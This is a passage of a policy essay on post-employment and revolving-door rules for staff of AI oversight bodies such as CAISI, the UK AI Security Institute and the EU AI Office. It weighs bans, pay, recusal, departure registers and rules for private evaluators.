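Joining the government can also be costly, as the case of Collin Burns shows. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department replaced him with the scientist Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White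 House adviser who later joined OpenAI, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, according to a press report reposted by longform.social.

Fall resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent leader. This is only one case, but an AI researcher who followed it might worry more about losing the job for political reasons than about being barred from contacting NIST after leaving.

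### What a CAISI engineer may do after leaving

CAISI staff are subject to section 207, like other federal employees. The highest salary in the February advertisement is $20 below the $197,220 threshold for the one-year ban, but it includes a supplement for working in an expensive city, which doesn't count toward the threshold. Most CAISI engineers are therefore probably well below the threshold and subject only to the bans on switching sides.

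Suppose a government engineer tests an unreleased OpenAI model and then joins OpenAI as a researcher. The test probably counts as a specific matter, since it concerns one model from one company. If so, she can never represent OpenAI before the government about that test. But she can start work immediately, help build the next model, and explain in general terms how government testers think. She cannot reveal confidential information, such as unpublished test questions or another company's results.

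Even some direct contact may be legal. The Department of Commerce says a purely factual answer doesn't count as an attempt to influence the government, so a former engineer who explains to CAISI how a new model works might not break a representation ban. The rules also exempt communicating scientific or technical information if the Secretary of Commerce certifies it in advance.

The one-year ban has another gap, even for the senior staff it covers, because it treats NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, as separate agencies. A former CAISI director who joined an AI company could ask the bureau to relax controls on the company's models in their first week there, as long as they had not worked on or supervised that specific case. Only officials whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms face a ban that covers the whole Commerce Department. For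 an AI company, access to export-control officials could be more valuable than access to NIST.

British and EU staff come under the permission systems that cover other officials there.

| Body | Ordinary technical staff | Most senior staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May take any job without approval, but may not represent the employer on specific matters they worked on | The same, and may not contact NIST for the employer for a year |
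| UK AI Security Institute | May need permission from their own department for one to two years | Need advice from the Civil Service Commission for two years |
| EU AI Office | Must report new jobs to the Commission for two years, and it may set conditions or refuse | The same, and normally may not lobby the Commission for a year on their recent work |

The British and EU systems could temporarily stop an engineer from joining an AI company, but the Commission rarely refuses permission. There is no known count of refusals or conditions imposed on staff of the UK institute or the AI Office.

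### What a one-year wait would cost

The salaries in this example are invented. Two people earn $195,000 at an AI oversight body, and each has an offer of $600,000 from an AI company. One is an engineer who would do research. The other is a government relations specialist who would mostly contact the oversight body. A representation ban would make the specialist less useful at first, so the company would pay them only $400,000 for the first year. Under an employment ban, either person could spend the year at a university, earning $250,000.

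| Rule | Engineer's pay in the first year | Specialist's pay in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| One-year representation ban | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| One-year employment ban | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The representation ban costs the engineer nothing and the specialist $200,000. The employment ban costs each of them $350,000.

A recruit might reasonably see the ban's $350,000 cost as large. An engineer who leaves industry for two years in government already gives up $810,000 in pay, and the ban would raise that total by 43%. To compensate fully for the ban, the agency would have to pay the engineer an extra $175,000 a year over a two-year stay, or $87,500 a year over four years. Short stays are likely at CAISI because NIST has advertised technical appointments that it can extend only up to four years without a new competition.

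The same $350,000 is a much weaker deterrent to leniency. An engineer already in government who expects to work ten more years would gain $4.05 million by moving to the company, and $350,000 is only about 9% of that.

The ban therefore affects the decision to join the government more than the decision to be lenient. A recruit compares the lost pay with a short period of public service, while an official who hopes for an industry job compares it with the rest of a career. A longer ban would deter more leniency, but recruits would also lose more pay.

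Someone who would give up $810,000 to work in government probably cares a great deal about the work and might accept a further loss. The ban could also change who applies, because people who want to return to an AI company would lose more than those who plan to stay in public service or return to a university. That might make the agency more independent, but it would leave it with less recent industry experience. As with the recruitment estimates for the general federal ban, nobody has observed how AI researchers respond to such a rule.

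### Is AI a special case?

One argument for treating AI differently is that knowledge in the field becomes outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold in roughly a year. An engineer who spends that year away from the most advanced models may come back with weaker skills. In the example above, if this lowered her industry pay by 10% for three years, the employment ban would cost her another $180,000, bringing the total to $530,000.

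Fast progress also makes some inside information lose value sooner, which is an argument for a shorter ban. A weakness in an unreleased model matters much less once the company has fixed it or replaced the model. But testing methods may stay useful much longer. IFP expects some of CAISI's tests to remain usable for "many years" before they need major updates. A former tester could help a company do well on those tests without making its model any safer, and a one-year ban would not prevent this.

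The value of contacts depends on turnover as well as time, as Strickland found for state legislators. CAISI has changed leaders several times, so a former employee may soon no longer know the people in charge. But colleagues who stay in technical posts could remain useful contacts for years.

These differences make it hard to choose a single waiting period. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that lets a former tester join an AI company but forbids her to prepare models for the tests she helped design for as long as the agency uses them. The rule would protect the tests without limiting her career much, though the agency would depend on the company to keep her away from that work.

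The other common argument, which is more persuasive, is that few employers have experience with the most advanced models, so an employment ban could rule out most relevant jobs. CAISI has had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and appears to have tested Anthropic's technology, so a tester might work on models from most of the leading US developers within a few years. Even a ban limited to companies whose models she had tested could then exclude nearly all the obvious employers. By contrast, the lead examiner of a US bank can go straight to a rival bank.

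However, this applies mainly to researchers who specialise in building or studying advanced models. CAISI also employs cybersecurity and biology experts, who can find work in many other industries. Even among the UK institute's technical staff, some came from academic and nonprofit laboratories, so AI companies are not the only employers that value these skills.

The case for some restriction is also stronger when there are few employers. De Chiara and Schwarz expect the promise of a job to be most credible when a company deals with the same agency repeatedly, and a few large AI companies submit one model after another to the same agency. But these companies compete for staff, so a tester who finds a serious flaw in one company's model might become more attractive to its rivals. An official who can expect several offers has less need to please any one company.

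AI therefore differs from other industries mostly in degree. AI specialists would lose unusually much under an employment ban, but the temptation could also be unusually strong. Matching a rule to the person's work thus matters more than exempting the whole field.

### Expertise as a protection against capture

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on US AI policy. The experts most often mentioned companies' influence over which issues policymakers discuss (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). The revolving door was not among the six channels they mentioned most often.

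These are opinions from a small group, so they don't measure how much influence each channel has. Experts may also mention job moves less often because they are harder to see than a public campaign. But nothing in the interviews suggests that later jobs are the main way AI companies influence policy. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, and an employment ban could make that harder to achieve.

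An agency without its own experts has to rely on the companies it oversees. IFP argues that AI companies know much more than the government does because competition leads them to keep their models' abilities secret. A ban that drove away capable testers could therefore reduce the influence companies gain through hiring but increase the influence they gain when the agency depends on them for information. Similarly, less experienced utility commissioners may find it harder to challenge a company's figures.

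In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that industry has an information advantage. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and traced the sources they cited. Among comments of similar length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry dominate the information regulators receive.

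This is reassuring about public comments but less informative about technical oversight. A company's most valuable information is often unpublished knowledge of its own models, which would not appear in a list of citations. Officials may learn it in private meetings or through a model test, and an agency needs people who can tell whether it is complete.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that rules written for a fast-changing technology are especially prone to capture, because large companies help to shape them and officials can't keep up. He would rely mostly on general laws about harm, fraud and contracts, which courts apply to every industry. This could leave fewer specialist officials for companies to influence. But courts would still need expertise to understand what an AI system did, and lawsuits filed after harm occurs would not replace testing a model before its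 release.

CAISI's recent history also suggests that pressure can come from higher levels of government. ABC News reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear the government could soften the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. According to Transformer, the administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Restricting the jobs engineers can take after they leave would not address such pressure.

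Companies don't always want a weak overseer, either. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may want an independent check on safety, although a favourable result on a government test could also help it sell its models.

### Alternatives to longer bans

The most direct alternative is higher pay, which makes recruiting easier and reduces the gain from leaving. If CAISI raised the pay of 40 technical staff from $195,000 to $300,000, the gap with the AI company in the earlier example would shrink from $405,000 to $300,000 a year. The raises would cost $4.2 million a year, or 28% of CAISI's current budget. That is a lot for CAISI but very little for the federal government, and IFP estimates that CAISI already needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

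Higher pay would also bring some engineers under section 207's one-year post-employment ban, which would apply to those whose base pay rose above $197,220. The ban would hardly affect those who planned to do research, but it would restrict anyone who wanted to represent a company before NIST. Congress could therefore combine a raise with a modest restriction without offering recruits a worse deal overall.

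A paid waiting period would still keep people out of AI companies for a time, but they would lose less money. If the government paid the engineer's old salary during a one-year employment ban and let her keep the $250,000 university job as well, the ban would cost her $155,000 instead of $350,000. If ten people left CAISI each year, the payments would total nearly $2 million a year. The policy would be easier to justify for a few senior officials with sensitive information than for every engineer. It would also do little to deter leniency toward AI companies, because officials could still take jobs there after the ban.

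Recusal on entry addresses the outlook that people bring from industry. If a former OpenAI engineer had to avoid OpenAI's models for the three to five years in which bias was strongest among SEC reviewers, the recusal could last a whole four-year appointment at CAISI. A small team might do better to let the engineer take part but give a colleague from elsewhere the final say. Recusal is harder still for a director, who is responsible for every test.

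CAISI's technical staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The disclosure can reveal shares in an AI company, but not loyalty to former colleagues or hopes of a job in the industry.

A public register of departures could list each former employee's role, leaving date and next employer. It would not restrict anyone and would take little work for a body with a few dozen staff, though the agency might need to protect people in sensitive security posts. Researchers could then check whether testers were more lenient toward companies they later joined, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. They would also need the test results, so the register would be much more useful if CAISI resumed publishing its reports.

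Secondments let an agency borrow experts for a limited time. CAISI offers guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and IFP suggests temporary assignments under an existing federal programme, though only as a stopgap. An engineer on loan from an AI company knows which employer to please, so a secondment could create a stronger conflict of interest than an ordinary job move. A university researcher has less reason to favour a company, unless that company funds the researcher's work.

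Outside funding raises a similar concern. IFP supports a bill to create a nonprofit foundation that would let companies and philanthropies help pay for fellowships and other programmes at NIST. This might bring more talent to CAISI, but AI companies could end up paying for people at the NIST office that tests their models. A rule barring such money from model testing would reduce the conflict.

None of these measures fully replaces a restriction on later jobs. Higher pay and secondments mainly protect expertise, while recusal and public registers make favours harder to do or hide. CAISI would probably lose less expertise if it combined better pay, limits on specific confidential work and a register than if it imposed a general employment ban. There is no direct evidence yet that this combination would also prevent more leniency.

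### Private evaluators and new laws

Since October 2026, private evaluators have also worked inside AI companies. They may learn more about a company's unreleased models than government testers do, and the company can easily see who would make a good employee. Section 207 does not cover them because they are not former government staff. Any limit on their later jobs would have to come from a contract or the company's own policy.

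A contract may not be enough to keep evaluators from joining the companies they evaluate, because California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from taking a later job. An AI company could instead publicly promise to wait a year before hiring anyone who has evaluated it. This would reduce evaluators' temptation to please that company, though they could still join a competitor.

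Private evaluators could become more important if governments gave them an official role. Ball proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and participating developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies would give evaluators more places to work besides AI companies. But a body that competes for developers' business may have a reason to be lenient, and restrictions on individual employees would not remove that incentive. Ball therefore includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to compete.

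A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would move in a similar direction. According to Transformer, it would require leading AI companies to have an auditor licensed and overseen by CAISI, though not to follow the auditor's advice. A second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's current role into law, raise its budget to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no new post-employment rules.

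A law on AI may not need its own revolving-door rules if general ones already apply. Section 207 would cover CAISI wherever it sat in the federal government, although a move out of NIST would change which officials its former senior staff were barred from contacting. State revolving-door laws tend to cover large parts of the state workforce, so they could apply to a new state AI office without mentioning it. These general rules would not cover private auditors unless lawmakers added them.

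Licensing would also give CAISI officials a new way to do favours. Unlike most of CAISI's current research, a decision to approve or reject an auditor would clearly help or hurt a named organisation, so De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban would be easier to apply. The ban would keep officials from joining an auditor they had approved. It would also need to cover the AI companies that use the auditor, or one of them could reward the official with a job instead.
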